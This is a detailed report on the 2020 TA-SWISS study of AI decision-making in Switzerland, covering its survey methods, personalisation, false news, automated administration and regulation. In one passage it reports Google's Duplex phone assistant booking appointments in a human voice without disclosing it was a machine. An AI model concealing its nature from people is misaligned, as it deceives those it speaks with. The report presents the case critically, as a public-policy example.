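# The TA-SWISS study "Wenn Algorithmen für uns entscheiden" (2020): content and findings

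## How the study was made and what it means by an AI decision

*Wenn Algorithmen für uns entscheiden* ("When algorithms decide for us", 2020), by Christen, Mader and colleagues, examines the opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in Switzerland. TA-SWISS, the Swiss foundation for technology assessment, commissioned the study. Technology assessment is research into the likely social effects of a technology, usually for a parliament or government. vdf Hochschulverlag published the 360-page study in German on 15 April 2020. TA-SWISS condensed it for general readers in *Kopflos klug* (2020), which appeared in English as *Brainless but brilliant* (2020).

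Swiss technology assessment had already covered AI in the late 1980s, with studies of expert systems, which are programs that apply stored knowledge and rules to specialist questions. By 2020, better machine learning, faster computers and far more data had together produced systems that could recognise images and translate text, tasks at which ordinary programs had failed.

### Commission, authors and scope

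Christen and colleagues asked what will follow if newer forms of AI support, or even automate, decisions in important areas of society, and how people should judge those changes. They examined five areas: work, education and research, consumption, media, and public administration and the courts. They concentrated on Switzerland and on the five to ten years from 2020.

Eighteen authors from three institutes divided the work. Researchers from the University of Zurich's Digital Society Initiative wrote most of the technical background and the parts on ethics, law, consumption, media and public administration. Markus Christen, from the same group, edited the study. Empa, the Swiss federal materials research institute, wrote the part on education and research and helped with the technical concepts. The Institute of Technology Assessment at the Austrian Academy of Sciences in Vienna covered work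 and the international debate on AI ethics. Each team was also mainly responsible for the recommendations in its field, so much of the advice on public administration comes from a single author, Nadja Braun Binder.

TA-SWISS left medicine out of the study's brief. The study also excludes self-driving cars, which other TA-SWISS projects covered, and autonomous weapons, which were already being debated separately. It leaves out superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in general and not just at particular tasks, because its authors thought the discussion relied too heavily on speculation, for instance about whether such a system would be conscious. Two of the excluded topics still appear in the study. Its example of an AI decision is a self-driving car, and the authors tested the experts' trust in AI with a story about a skin clinic.

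### The surveys and workshops

The team first reviewed the literature in each field, then held in-depth interviews with three to five specialists per field, whom it chose at its own discretion. It used the literature and interviews to write the questionnaires for its main instrument, a two-round online survey of specialists.

The team recruited participants by email from six lists. The largest were TA-SWISS's own pool of experts, with about 4,000 names, and the pool of the Digital Switzerland strategy, with about 1,600. The others came from SwissCognitive (a network of companies and others interested in AI), the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences, a computing society and the team's own contacts. Because the lists overlapped and recipients could pass the link on, the team could only guess that several thousand people received it.

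The first round ran from 3 December 2018 to 15 January 2019 and mainly covered the uses of AI that respondents expected and the effects they thought these would have. The survey link drew 851 clicks, and 388 people answered. The authors kept the 307 who had fully answered the questions on at least one field. The second round, from 24 April to 16 May 2019, went only to people who had taken part in the first and agreed to continue. It covered remedies and produced 111 usable responses. Respondents rated each measure separately for effectiveness and desirability, since some measures, such as certain kinds of censorship, might work and still be unwelcome.

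A separate survey of the general population, conducted with the engineering academy and the foundation Risiko-Dialog from 30 April to 28 May 2019, covered consumption and ethics.

| | Experts, first round | Experts, second round | Population survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable responses | 307 | 111 | 269 |
| Women | 24% | 16% | 45% |
| Average age | 48.1 | 48.4 | 52.4 |
| University education | 84% | 86% | 78% |

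None of these is a random sample. The experts were self-selected from lists of people who mostly already had a professional interest in technology. If 60% of them favour a measure, that figure describes the people who answered, not Swiss experts in general. Only 53 to 70 people rated the measures in each field in the second round, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 12 to 14 percentage points either way. The second round also leaned further towards men and people with technical training (59%, against 52% in the first). The population survey is a poor guide to the Swiss public because its organisers used their own contacts to find respondents, nearly four in five of whom had been to university.

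Such a survey can still show how widely informed people disagree, and separate the measures most of them like from those most of them reject. This is close to the authors' aim, which was to widen the range of opinion and find their own blind spots. They state explicitly that they did not want to leave the choice of recommendations to the respondents.

Two workshops followed. The first is dated June 2019 in the methods chapter but 22 May in the annex. The team invited 40 people, of whom 15 declined and 10 could come for only half the day. Among the survey's participants, the team had considered only native speakers of German or French who lived in Switzerland or just across the border, which excluded most of its international participants. Groups of four or five discussed possible recommendations field by field. On 22 August 2019, the team presented a draft of the study, including its recommendations,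 to the project's advisory group, and then worked the group's comments into the final text.

### From designed to trained algorithms

A change in how algorithms are developed underlies the study. In the older approach, as Christen and colleagues describe it, people define a problem, write a program to solve it and use it in a clearly bounded area. If it works badly, people notice and correct it. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to work out doses of antibiotics, was one such program. It combined medical knowledge with logical rules, and a user could trace exactly how it reached a proposal.

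In the newer approach, a large body of data defines the problem, though people often understand that data only in part. Training on the data produces the algorithm. The short version of the study gives a related example, AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go from Google's subsidiary DeepMind. It started with the rules and random play and reached professional strength within three days. Unlike earlier versions, which had learned from the games of strong human players, it learned from games it played itself.

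The authors worry about what happens after training. When a system also gathers new data and adjusts to it on its own, people begin to lose control over how the algorithm is used and corrected. The authors expected algorithms to move gradually from supporting decisions to making them, in areas such as lending, hiring and legal checks. They present the contrast as a simplification, which is fair, because several of the systems they discuss later did not learn from data. Some Swiss police forces, for example, were forecasting burglaries with if-then rules.

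### AI results and AI decisions

Christen and colleagues define an AI technology as a single function that a computer can carry out, such as machine learning, and an AI system as a combination of several of these technologies for a particular context. They call the output of one basic function, such as recognising a pattern or making a forecast, an "AI result" (*KI-Ergebnis*), and regard it as a decision only in a rudimentary sense. An "AI decision" (*KI-Entscheidung*) is a conclusion of an AI system that has effects in the real world and depends on human decisions at three levels.

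The study's example is a self-driving car. One component recognises a speed limit sign, which is an AI result. Other components detect a slower vehicle ahead and use databases to calculate how likely a right turn is. The system combines these results and concludes that the car should go more slowly than the sign allows. This conclusion is an AI decision.

The three levels of human choice are these:

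- **Design.** People choose which technologies to combine into a system, and how.
- **Deployment**, which the authors call the strategic level. Someone decides to use the system in a given setting, perhaps in place of a human decision-maker.
- **Oversight**, their tactical level. Someone settles when and how people will check what the system concludes.

People can oversee an AI system in several ways. A human in the loop chooses among the system's proposals, while a human on the loop watches the system and can veto its decisions. People and the system may also work as a cooperative group, or the system may run on its own while people audit its decisions at intervals.

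A bank loan shows how the levels work together. In the traditional procedure, as TA-SWISS describes it, a trained employee assesses an application using set criteria and experience. The software instead analyses existing customers' personal details, finances and repayment records to produce a model that predicts how likely a new customer is to repay. If the model gives an applicant a 92% likelihood of repaying, that figure is an AI result, and the loan has not yet been granted or refused.

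The number is turned into a decision by a cut-off, which people set when they design the system. Suppose the bank earns 1,000 francs on a loan that is repaid and loses 9,000 on one that fails (the figures are invented). It then breaks even at a 90% chance of repayment. For an applicant with a 92% chance, the expected gain is 0.92 × 1,000 − 0.08 × 9,000 = 200 francs, and with a cut-off of 90% the AI decision is to grant the loan. A more cautious designer might set the cut-off at 95%, and the AI decision would then be to refuse the same applicant, even though the AI result is still 92%.

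At the level of deployment, the bank's managers decide whether to use the software and for what. They might use it for small consumer loans and leave mortgages to their staff. The last level is oversight, where the bank can have an employee choose among the software's proposals, let the software decide while an employee holds a veto, or review a batch of refusals every few months. The applicant may never learn which arrangement applied, though it greatly affects the chance that somebody will catch a mistake.

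TA-SWISS points out that even when a person makes the final decision, problems arise if that person understands the tool less and less. An employee who sees "92%" without any reasons can accept or distrust the number but can hardly check it.

### Four problems in individual systems

Christen and colleagues sort the difficulties of individual systems into four groups, and how serious each one is depends on the application.

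An algorithm trained on one-sided data will be one-sided too, and users can rarely spot the fault in a set of several million entries. Someone may have manipulated the data on purpose, but old habits and unexamined value judgements are enough to skew them. For example, a bank that used to turn away a certain group of customers has few records of that group repaying loans, so a model trained on those records has little evidence that the group repays. TA-SWISS adds that careful use of AI can also help uncover such distortions.

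The black box problem is the difficulty of finding out how a trained neural network reached its output. MYCIN's users did not have this problem. Developers specify the initial neural network, but its connections and their weights change over many rounds of training, until even the developers cannot say how it arrives at its answer. They are left with a set of equations that have no obvious physical or logical basis.

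Fairness is a separate matter from bias, because the algorithm itself can favour some values and interests over others, whatever the quality of the data. Developers have to translate legal norms into something a computer can process, and some of the requirements exclude one another mathematically. In the loan example, a model might sort applicants into "safe", of whom 95% repay, and "doubtful", of whom 60% repay, with the same rates in two groups of customers. The score is then fair in the sense that it means the same for everyone. But if group A has 80 safe and 20 doubtful applicants in every hundred, and group B has 40 and 60, a bank that refuses all doubtful applicants turns away 12 of the 88 people in group A who would have repaid (14%), and 36 of the 74 in group B (49%). With this model, the bank can even out those shares only by treating the same score differently in the two groups,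 so somebody has to choose which kind of fairness counts.

All of this raises the question of how far people should trust such systems, and on what grounds. The study cites Jago and Laurin (2017) to support the view that people trust automated decisions too much because they consider them more objective. It also cites Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) for the opposite effect, algorithm aversion, in which people prefer a human decision even when they know that the machine's is better.

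As a test, the authors then asked the experts to imagine a skin clinic that has bought software to diagnose skin cancer. The software, a neural network trained on more than 400,000 images, is right in 95% of cases, as is the clinic's dermatologist. The experts had to say whose diagnosis they would trust more. On the facts given, the rational answer is "both equally". In the population survey, the authors added two stories with the same structure, one about selecting job applicants and one about deleting fake news.

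In the medical case, experts and lay people hardly differed, though lay people leaned somewhat more towards the doctor. Lay answers varied greatly between the stories, however. Respondents trusted AI clearly less when it selected staff and clearly more when it detected fake news. Each of the 269 people saw only one story, so each of these results is based on roughly 90 answers from a highly educated group. The direction of the differences is still interesting because the stories had a similar structure and differed mainly in setting. It makes general statements about whether "people trust AI" look doubtful.

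Respondents next judged who was morally responsible when an error in the story had grave consequences. Lay people blamed the system and its technicians more than the experts did. In all three stories, though, respondents assigned the most responsibility for an AI error to the person who had decided to use the AI, which places it mainly at the level of deployment.

In the second round of the expert survey, 73% of the 111 respondents agreed that an AI system only ever gives recommendations, which a person must check, and that moral responsibility lies with the user alone. Yet 70% rejected the idea that a developer bears no moral responsibility when a user has trained the system on inadequate data. Many respondents must have held both views. Perhaps they read "alone" loosely, or wanted a person to answer for every decision but had not settled on which person.

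### Two assumptions in 2026

Christen and colleagues assumed that AI in the near future would remain "applied" AI, which human experts must set up for a particular context, rather than general AI that can handle a broad range of tasks. This assumption failed within the period the study looked ahead to. By 2026, AI companies were offering the public general-purpose agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects. A private customer can now use a single product for tasks from several of the study's five fields. The study's field-by-field approach suits a loan-scoring program better than it suits such an agent.

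The study also held that a complete separation of AI decisions from human ones was not realistic. This claim has held up better, partly because the study's definition is so wide. When one of these agents makes a purchase, a company's staff have designed the agent and a user has chosen to connect a shopping account. If the user never looks at the individual purchases, that is a choice about oversight and counts as the third human decision. Under this definition, it is hard to think of anything a machine could do that would count as separate from human decisions.

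The definition does not support the stronger claim that a person is closely involved in each decision, and agents that act unprompted make that claim less true. One act of consent can cover a long series of purchases and messages that nobody reviews. The study anticipates this difficulty in one of the open research questions at its end, which asks what "human control" still means when people keep the power to decide at some higher level but may no longer notice or use that power.

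## Consumption and media

Shopping and reading news online are probably the most common ways people encounter AI, often without knowing it. In both, a system uses data about a person and about others to guess what that person wants, then selects from a huge supply to match. This personalisation can apply to offers, prices or news. It accounts for most of the benefits that Christen and colleagues found in these two fields, and for many of their worries.

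### From mouse movements to a price

Early recommendation systems asked customers what they liked and sorted the available products accordingly. Newer ones rely on observation. According to TA-SWISS, an online shop's system analyses all purchases on the platform, customers' personal details, how long visitors stay on a page and how they move the mouse. It uses this data to infer what particular groups of customers prefer. A visitor who behaves like one of these groups then sees products that the group tends to buy, usually without having asked for a suggestion. Personalised advertising works similarly.

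A system can also use the same data to set the price by estimating how much a customer is willing to pay. In the study's terms, the estimate is an AI result and the price shown is an AI decision. In an invented example, a pair of headphones costs a shop 40 francs, and one customer would pay up to 100 francs and another up to 80. If the shop must charge both the same price, the most profitable price is 80 francs, which gives a total profit of 80 francs. If it can tell the customers apart, it can charge them 100 and 80 francs and make a profit of 100. The extra 20 francs come from the first customer, who is unlikely to notice unless the two compare prices.

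Sellers also waste less advertising on people who will never buy, and chatbots can answer their customers' routine questions. Netflix estimated that its recommendation system could save it a billion dollars a year. Consumers benefit mainly from help sorting through an unmanageable supply. Facebook users, for instance, had more than 1,500 new posts a day waiting in their networks and read about 300 of them. A system might also suggest a more expensive but more sustainable product to someone who cares about the environment.

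Several figures for sellers come from companies and consultants with a stake in the technology. It is also unclear how much buyers want personalisation. In a 2018 German survey cited by Christen and colleagues, almost a third of respondents accepted personalised advertising as a legitimate way to fund social media, but 74% favoured a free service with non-personalised advertising.

### What customers cannot see

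In May 2018, Google presented Duplex, a digital assistant that phoned restaurants and hairdressers to make bookings for its owner. It had a convincing human voice, complete with "hm" and "aha". In the demonstration calls, it did not disclose that it was a machine to the people who answered, who were not necessarily Google customers. After much public criticism, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself as a machine.

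An announcement at the start of a call solves the problem for Duplex, but most personalisation happens in the background. In 2018, a start-up used cameras on some advertising screens at Zurich's main station to estimate the age and gender of passers-by and choose an advertisement for them. Nobody told the passers-by beforehand, and the operators presumed their consent.

Consent is a weak safeguard even when companies ask for it. By one estimate in the study, the average person would need 76 full working days a year to read the terms of all the services they use. The software company PC Pitstop once hid an offer of 1,000 dollars in its terms, and nobody claimed the money until several months and thousands of sales later.

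People who do read the terms may still not realise what an algorithm can infer about them. Christen and colleagues cite a study of 86,220 volunteers (Youyou et al., 2015) in which a model given ten of a person's Facebook likes assessed their personality more accurately than a colleague did, and with 300 likes it was more accurate than a spouse.

Customers can also object to legal uses of their data. In February 2019, the telecoms company Swisscom announced that it could turn recorded customer calls into voice profiles. The software could also estimate a caller's personality, health and pay. Swisscom had not used those estimates, and its use of the voice data complied with data protection law, but public anger forced it to drop the service.

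### Markets with a few large firms

Personalisation improves with data, which favours the firms that already have the most. Better predictions attract more users, and their behaviour supplies more data. Customers also find it harder to leave, because a rival's system would have to learn their habits from scratch. The study reports that in Switzerland, Facebook's services account for about 66% of social media use on mobile devices and Google for about 95% of search advertising. A dominant firm can also steer purchases towards itself. According to a 2017 analysis, Amazon's assistant Alexa recommended the company's own products eight times as often as would be expected from their sales.

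Some specialists are less worried, because they see little difference between data and other advantages of size. They also point out that a person can give the same data to several companies. This holds more for a date of birth than for five years of clicks, which only the first company has recorded and which the customer can pass on only if that company releases them.

The 72 experts who answered the first-round questions on consumption expected both trends to continue. Between 86% and 92% rated customer profiling, recommendations and personalised communication as very or extremely important uses of AI over the next five to ten years, but only 54% said the same of personalised prices. Nearly all (94%) thought it likely that data and market power would become concentrated in a few firms.

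In the second round, 53 experts rated possible remedies. For protecting privacy, they had the most confidence in outside checks. Some 77% thought independent testing of the data would be effective, and 74% thought so of giving researchers, journalists and regulators temporary access to data and algorithms. Fewer thought so of full enforcement of EU data protection law (60%) or a label showing where an AI system came from (36%). The population survey also covered oligopolies, meaning markets that a few firms dominate.

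| Measure against data oligopolies | Experts who rated it effective | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Let customers transfer their data easily | 77% | 82% |
| Decentralised store for personal data | 68% | 78% |
| Central store run by the state | 56% | 52% |
| Accept the oligopolies and help to shape them | 55% | 32% |

Christen and colleagues describe the experts as rather critical of accepting oligopolies, which seems inconsistent with the 55% in their own chart. The experts seem to have been fairly willing to accept a few dominant companies, and the lay respondents much less so. The experts' ratings were higher throughout for desirability than for effectiveness. The experts also assigned more responsibility to consumers than they did to the people affected in any other field, which surprised Christen and colleagues because consumers have so little power over the companies they deal with.

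### The advice on consumption

At the workshop, participants discussed a "data cockpit" in which customers would set which data each service may use and share. Critics replied that nobody could manage such settings for every service. The group then considered a central register, where people would state their wishes once and companies would have to check them before using any data.

The first recommendation is that companies explain their use of AI and personal data as simply as possible. Customers should easily see which parts of a service are personalised, such as the price or the advertising. They should be able to find out within about three clicks who collects which data and why. Symbols and short texts would come before the full privacy statement. The study also recommends testing the idea of the register.

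The second recommendation is that legislators examine data portability, the right to move one's data to another provider. It is difficult to decide which data this right should cover. In EU law and the Swiss draft law of the time, it covered only data that the user had provided. For a music service, that might include the playlists a listener has made but not the taste profile the system has computed from years of listening, even though this profile is what makes the service hard to leave.

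Workshop participants wanted the right to cover such inferred data as far as possible. The study is more cautious, partly because the law has no agreed definition of inferred data. It recommends that legislators watch developments and clarify the point, which makes the recommendation weakest where customers are most tightly bound.

### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

In 2017, 83% of people in Switzerland read news online and 45% got news from social media. Algorithms select much of this news, using the same kind of data that online shops use. A filter bubble is the isolation that can result when people see only information that fits their presumed preferences. An echo chamber is an online space whose members share similar ideas and meet no criticism or opposing views.

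Ranking articles by predicted interest could produce a filter bubble even for a fairly open-minded reader. Suppose someone opens 60% of the articles they see from one political side and 40% of those from the other (these figures are invented). A system that fills ten places with the articles this reader is most likely to open may take all ten from the first side. The reader then can't click on the other side's articles, so the system gathers no new evidence of interest in them. Social networks can strengthen the effect, because friends recommend what they like and the algorithm promotes what is already popular among them.

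The evidence that this was happening on a large scale was weak. Most of the research that Christen and colleagues reviewed found that people's online networks were no more uniform than their offline ones, and that most people's online news was fairly moderate and varied. News aggregators did not in themselves seem to divide readers further. Christen and colleagues concluded that the problem had not yet spread but expected more personalisation to make it worse, a forecast that has little support in the studies they reviewed.

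The experts saw things quite differently. Of the 55 who answered on media in the second round, 72 to 79%, depending on the type of content, thought that what users see online lacks variety. About 43% believed that online networks were less diverse than offline ones, while 29% thought them more diverse. The team had asked these questions to find out whether the experts' impressions matched the research. The mismatch on this topic is a reason to treat the experts' other judgements about media only as informed opinion.

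### False news

The study had firmer evidence on false news. It describes trolls, who post provocative comments, sometimes for pay, and social bots, programs that spread messages on social networks. Bots can make a politician or an opinion look more popular than it is. Because ranking algorithms favour popular items, this fake popularity can attract real readers. People also place invented stories with local news outlets that have little capacity to check them, and national media pick the stories up from there.

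According to one analysis in the study, bots produced about 3.8 million tweets during the 2016 US election campaign, and people produced about 17 million. Another found that bots had spread roughly a third of all articles from low-credibility sources. In Germany, seven of the ten most widely shared stories about Angela Merkel were false. These figures do not measure how many readers believed false news or changed their vote.

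AI played only a small part in disinformation at the time, since most social bots were simple programs. The study predicted that its role would grow, mainly through deepfakes, which are realistic forgeries of photos, videos or voices made with machine learning. In the first round of the survey, 47% of experts thought AI would make false news harder to recognise, while 29% expected it to help more with detection.

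Low trust in the media makes false news harder to counter. In the 2017 Reuters Digital News Report, an international survey, fewer than half of respondents in almost every country thought traditional media were good at separating fact from fiction, and far fewer thought so of social media. The study's chart of these answers leaves out Switzerland, but 46% of Swiss respondents said they generally trusted the news.

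### AI in Swiss journalism

Of the 67 experts who answered on media in the first round, 82% agreed that deepfakes would undermine the credibility of the media as a whole, and 73% thought that automatically written short articles lowered quality. They disagreed on whether and when AI systems would write more than half of all short news items. While 64% rejected the view that personalised content on news sites was a good thing, only 34% rejected it for suggestions of further articles.

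In a later survey of 730 Swiss media professionals, summarised in the University of Zurich's *Clear Majority of Swiss Media Professionals Use AI Tools* (2025), 87% of respondents said they used AI tools at least occasionally. They used them mostly to transcribe recordings, improve texts and find ideas for headlines, and hardly ever to produce whole articles, images or videos. By the journalists' own account, newsrooms had therefore not become automated by 2025 in the way the experts had debated in 2019.

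About a third of respondents said that AI had improved the quality of their reporting, while 38% saw little or no improvement. About 15% reported that AI had led to errors in their newsroom, and 18% lacked the time to check its output carefully. Asked about Swiss journalism as a whole, 61% assumed that AI encourages the spread of misinformation. This figure reflects the opinion of people working in journalism, as the survey did not measure misinformation itself.

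In 2020, Christen and colleagues feared that readers would each see a different selection of news, but 68% of the surveyed journalists expected content to become more uniform. Both could happen if algorithms distribute similar articles to different people. And 75% had observed a growing dependence on technology companies, so the concentration of power that the study described for consumers now worries the media as well.

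### Remedies and free speech

Experts favoured measures that tell users how a platform personalises content and give them control over it, but were split over banning algorithmic personalisation. To counter false news, 85% wanted social networks to set up internal controls and 60% wanted laws. But 78% agreed that giving private companies the power to censor news would endanger freedom of expression. In the second round, 25 respondents were clearly for a state authority against false news and 22 were clearly against it. Survey respondents generally thought blocking accounts that spread false news was effective. The workshop participants rejected this, and some feared that deleting posts could itself endanger democracy.

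The study's first recommendation on media is that platforms make it easy to see how personalisation affects the selection of content. Media companies would have to explain this in a standard notice and offer a feed without personalisation. On a news site, editors or the combined preferences of all readers could determine this feed, while a social network could show posts in chronological order. Users would also rate how balanced an article is, and developers could use the ratings to train algorithms that suggest more balanced or opposing articles.

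A chronological feed would remove the ranking that can create a filter bubble. It would do less to prevent an echo chamber, because users would still see posts from the people and pages they chose to follow. Ratings and combined preferences are instead vulnerable to bots, which could distort them just as they inflate the popularity of posts.

The second recommendation is that the federal government, together with media companies and civil society, should promote public debate about false news, filter bubbles and echo chambers. It also calls for the police, the intelligence service and the army to learn to identify systematic disinformation campaigns more quickly and inform the public about them, under parliamentary control.

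This raises a concern about free speech, since the state would be examining political messages and publicly calling some of them manipulation. Christen and colleagues acknowledge that this touches on the freedom to vote and to hold opinions, including a right to be wrong. They also note that any rating of news presupposes an authority that decides what is true or balanced. They therefore propose that the security services detect campaigns and report on them regularly, with political neutrality, but the recommendation gives them no power to delete anything. A broad debate that includes the media and political parties would address how to judge truth and balance, and no single actor, such as a platform, should settle the question.

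The separation helps most when a campaign can be identified by its methods, such as the use of thousands of fake accounts. Officials can expose those accounts without ruling on whether the message is true. It helps less when real people organise a misleading campaign before a popular vote. The recommendation also covers domestic campaigns, and a public warning from the intelligence service a week before the vote could itself sway the result. Parliament might well find fault with such a warning, but only after the vote.

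## Public administration, the courts and the study's advice on regulation

Christen and colleagues hold public bodies to a stricter standard than companies because the state usually acts from a superior position and without the consent of the people concerned, and can sometimes use force. Swiss lawyers call this sovereign action (*hoheitliches Handeln*). A taxpayer, for example, cannot choose a different tax office the way a customer can choose a different online shop. In return for this power, fundamental rights bind the state and anyone who performs its tasks, including when an authority uses AI.

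Strict procedural guarantees apply when an administrative act changes a person's legal position, as a tax assessment or the withdrawal of a driving licence does. A chatbot's answer to a question about opening hours has no such effect. Software that checks tax returns for signs of fraud lies in between, because it helps officials prepare a binding decision.

In 2020, most examples of AI in government came from abroad. Germany had created a legal basis for fully automated tax assessment in 2017. The study found no use of AI in Swiss tax assessments, although the Swiss government had drafted provisions for automated rulings on customs duties and on taxes on tobacco, beer and mineral oil. The surveyed experts expected Switzerland to stay cautious. Of these experts, 51% thought it likely that AI would handle simple cases there without human involvement within five to ten years, and 21% thought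 this likely for complex cases.

### A tax ruling put to the test

In this invented example, a canton uses the kind of system that the study describes in Germany. Software gives every tax return a fraud score. It flags a self-employed electrician's return, and the tax office then disallows 6,000 francs of her expenses.

An authority must give reasons for a ruling so that the person affected can understand it and appeal against it. This duty follows from the right to be heard in Article 29 of the Federal Constitution. Legal scholars disagree about whether an authority can meet the duty when it uses a trained neural network. Rechsteiner (2018), whom the study cites, has doubts because nobody can follow the steps inside such a system. Others reply that the authority need not describe every computing step, because an official does not have to record every thought behind a decision either.

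Which side is right depends on how the office uses the score. If the score only led an official to open the file, and the official then found that some of the invoices were for the electrician's own kitchen, the office can give complete reasons for its ruling without mentioning the score. But if the office disallowed the expenses because returns like hers are usually inflated, the score is the reason for the ruling, and the office cannot explain the score.

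The electrician also has a right to comment before a decision goes against her. Rechsteiner would therefore allow fully automated rulings only where the authority grants what the person asked for. Nadja Braun Binder, one of the study's authors, had earlier proposed adding a free-text field to online forms. If someone writes in it, a human has to decide the case. This proposal allows more automation but protects the electrician less, because she would have to fill in the field before she knew that the office doubted her expenses.

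Discrimination is harder to detect from a single case. Suppose the canton's auditors used to concentrate on a few poorer districts. They will have found more fraud there, and software trained on their records will recommend more audits in the same districts. It can do this without any data on income or origin, because a postcode may indicate both. Christen and colleagues consider this the most difficult kind of bias to counter, because the data are correct and the software works as intended.

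The study also discusses the presumption of innocence, meaning protection from attracting the authorities' attention through no fault of one's own. In the first survey round, 69% of experts thought the risk of such attention likely. Even an accurate system can create this risk. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 tax returns are fraudulent, and the software catches 900 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It then flags 990 honest taxpayers and 900 fraudulent ones, so a flagged taxpayer is still more likely to be honest than not. Such a flag may be good enough for choosing which returns to check, but it is far too weak to justify a ruling.

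An Australian scheme, later known as Robodebt, automatically demanded welfare repayments from citizens, with no human check. Some demands were wrong, and people had to contest the errors themselves, which was hardest for disadvantaged groups. The study lists the scheme as an example of AI in taxation, although it concerned welfare and its errors came from averaging people's annual income rather than from machine learning.

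### Deference to machines

Having an official sign every ruling helps little if the official is prone to deference to machines (*Maschinenhörigkeit*), which means following a system's output without checking it. Of the experts surveyed, 76% thought this a likely problem in public administration. The survey's example was an official who lacks the motivation to justify a view that differs from the system's.

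An official who clears a taxpayer despite a fraud score has to defend that choice and may face questions if the taxpayer turns out to have cheated, while agreeing with the score takes little explanation. Better systems could increase the pressure to agree. In the second round, half of the 111 experts agreed that where AI does at least as well as specialists, people who decline to use it should have to justify that, and 32% disagreed. Such a rule makes sense for a doctor who ignores a good diagnostic tool, but in a tax office it would probably make officials even more reluctant to contradict the score.

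An official's signature can also affect whether citizens learn that a decision was automated. The draft data protection law of 2017 required federal bodies to label automated individual decisions, but only if no person had assessed the content. Signing a ruling without really assessing it should not count as an assessment, but the recipient cannot know how carefully the official read the file.

The study's survey listed three remedies: training for the people who use AI, regular reminders of its limits, and a second person to check important decisions. Between 66% and 75% of respondents thought each would be effective, and between 89% and 99% thought each desirable. But a second official who sees the same score has the same incentive to agree with it as the first. The check would be stronger if the second official judged the file before seeing the score.

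### Forecasts for police and courts

Predictive policing forecasts either where crimes will happen or who may become dangerous. In 2020, police in Aargau, Basel-Landschaft and the city of Zurich regularly used Precobs, a rule-based program that predicts burglaries by area. Like the tax audits, forecasts by area can reinforce themselves, because officers patrolling a poor district notice and report more offences there. This probably affects burglary forecasts less than forecasts of drug dealing, because victims report burglaries whether or not a patrol is nearby.

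Forecasts about individuals are more sensitive. Chicago used data on people's social contacts to estimate their risk of involvement in gang crime. Swiss police used several tools to assess individuals, including DyRiAS, but the study could not establish whether these relied on AI. It links to a report by the Swiss broadcaster SRF that police software wrongly suspected two out of three people, a higher share than in the tax example, where just over half of the flagged people were honest.

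Courts and prisons use forecasts of reoffending. The American program COMPAS calculates this risk from 137 characteristics and drew criticism for rating Black offenders as riskier than white ones. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score but not to treat it as decisive, which assumes judges can resist deferring to it. The police in Durham, England, had to adjust a similar tool so that it would not systematically give worse ratings to people from poorer neighbourhoods.

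In German-speaking Switzerland, a screening tool sorts offenders into three risk categories using their criminal records. The category helps determine whether a specialist examines the person more closely. The tool has a lot of influence even though it does not use deep learning. If it wrongly puts someone in the lowest category, the mistake may go unnoticed because no specialist looks at the case.

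The experts with a technical background tended to see AI as an opportunity for the rule of law, while the other experts saw it more as a threat.

### Safeguards for public administration

In the second round, 58 experts rated safeguards for public administration. They were most confident in the five transparency measures, such as telling the public where the state uses AI and giving individual reasons for every decision based on it. Each of these measures scored at least 67% for effectiveness and 78% for desirability. The experts were more divided on limiting the use of AI or data.

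| Safeguard | Effective | Desirable |
|---|---|---|
| AI may only make recommendations in profiling and forecasting | 76% | 84% |
| AI may only prepare decisions about places or objects, not people | 51% | 59% |
| No use until tests show no false suspicions | 36% | 54% |
| No use until tests show at most 1% false suspicions | 31% | 43% |
| Authorities may not pass personal data to other authorities | 47% | 43% |
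| The state may only use data it has collected itself | 23% | 45% |

Respondents clearly favoured the rule that AI may only make recommendations, but this is also the safeguard most weakened when people defer to machines. Their doubts about error limits seem justified, because a system that never flagged an innocent person would have to flag almost nobody, and the tax example shows how many honest people a 1% error rate can affect.

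The experts were less worried about discrimination than one would expect from the literature. It did not stand out among the risks in the first round, and the study added it to the second because researchers discuss it so much. The study suggests that the experts may not have expected discrimination to be a serious problem in Swiss administration.

Workshop participants said the administration's priorities should be to work out which uses of AI are risky, ensure that its data are good enough and remain able to give reasons for its decisions. They proposed grading risk by whom a system affects and whether it could interfere with fundamental rights. Data quality is a particular problem in Switzerland because federal departments, cantons and municipalities often store data separately and in different formats.

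The participants also wanted authorities to understand the systems they buy and to have access to expertise independent of the manufacturer. This would address dependence on IT suppliers outside Swiss jurisdiction, which experts had rated the most likely risk for the administration (90%). An authority might also have to explain in advance why it wants to use AI and how it will measure success. For important decisions about people, TA-SWISS adds that a human must normally both check and justify the system's result. Requiring a justification is more useful against deference than requiring a check, because the official has to write down reasons for the decision.

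### One AI law or rules for each field

The study's first general recommendation is that legislators regularly review each field, identify specific problems and, where necessary, solve them with rules that do not depend on a particular technology, rather than pass a general "AI law". Christen and colleagues argue that the uses of AI are too many and too hard to predict for a single set of rules. The danger depends on who uses a system, for what purpose, with which data and under which existing laws.

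Technology-neutral rules have a practical advantage in the public sector, because a law on machine learning would have covered neither Precobs nor the Australian scheme. AlgorithmWatch's *Swiss Edition of the Automating Society Report 2020* avoids this problem by examining "automated decision-making", a term that some specialists cited in the study also prefer.

The case for a general law starts from the problems that sectors share. The Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM) surveyed sector rules and found similar challenges across sectors, chiefly opaque decisions, data protection and discrimination, although each sector weighted them differently. Separate laws may solve the same problem several times and leave gaps between sectors, especially for general-purpose systems.

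The EU chose a general law, the AI Act, which the study could not assess because in 2020 the European Commission had only announced an initiative. The Act regulates AI uses according to their risk. It bans a few, sets strict duties for high-risk ones such as credit scoring and hiring, and places few or no duties on most others. This weakens the study's objection that AI raises too many different legal questions for uniform treatment. The workshop participants had also asked for risk categories.

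The objection still holds for the details. A general law can require a tax office to manage risks and supervise its software, but it is less suited to settling whether a free-text field satisfies the right to be heard, which is a question for administrative procedure law. A country could therefore reasonably have both a short general law for common problems and specific rules for each area.

### Why data protection law is not enough

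The second recommendation is that legislators should also not treat AI as mainly a data protection problem. Data protection law applies whenever an AI system uses personal data, including data it has inferred about someone. But the law regulates how organisations process data and is, in the study's words, largely blind to the consequences. It also does not cover risks from data about things rather than people.

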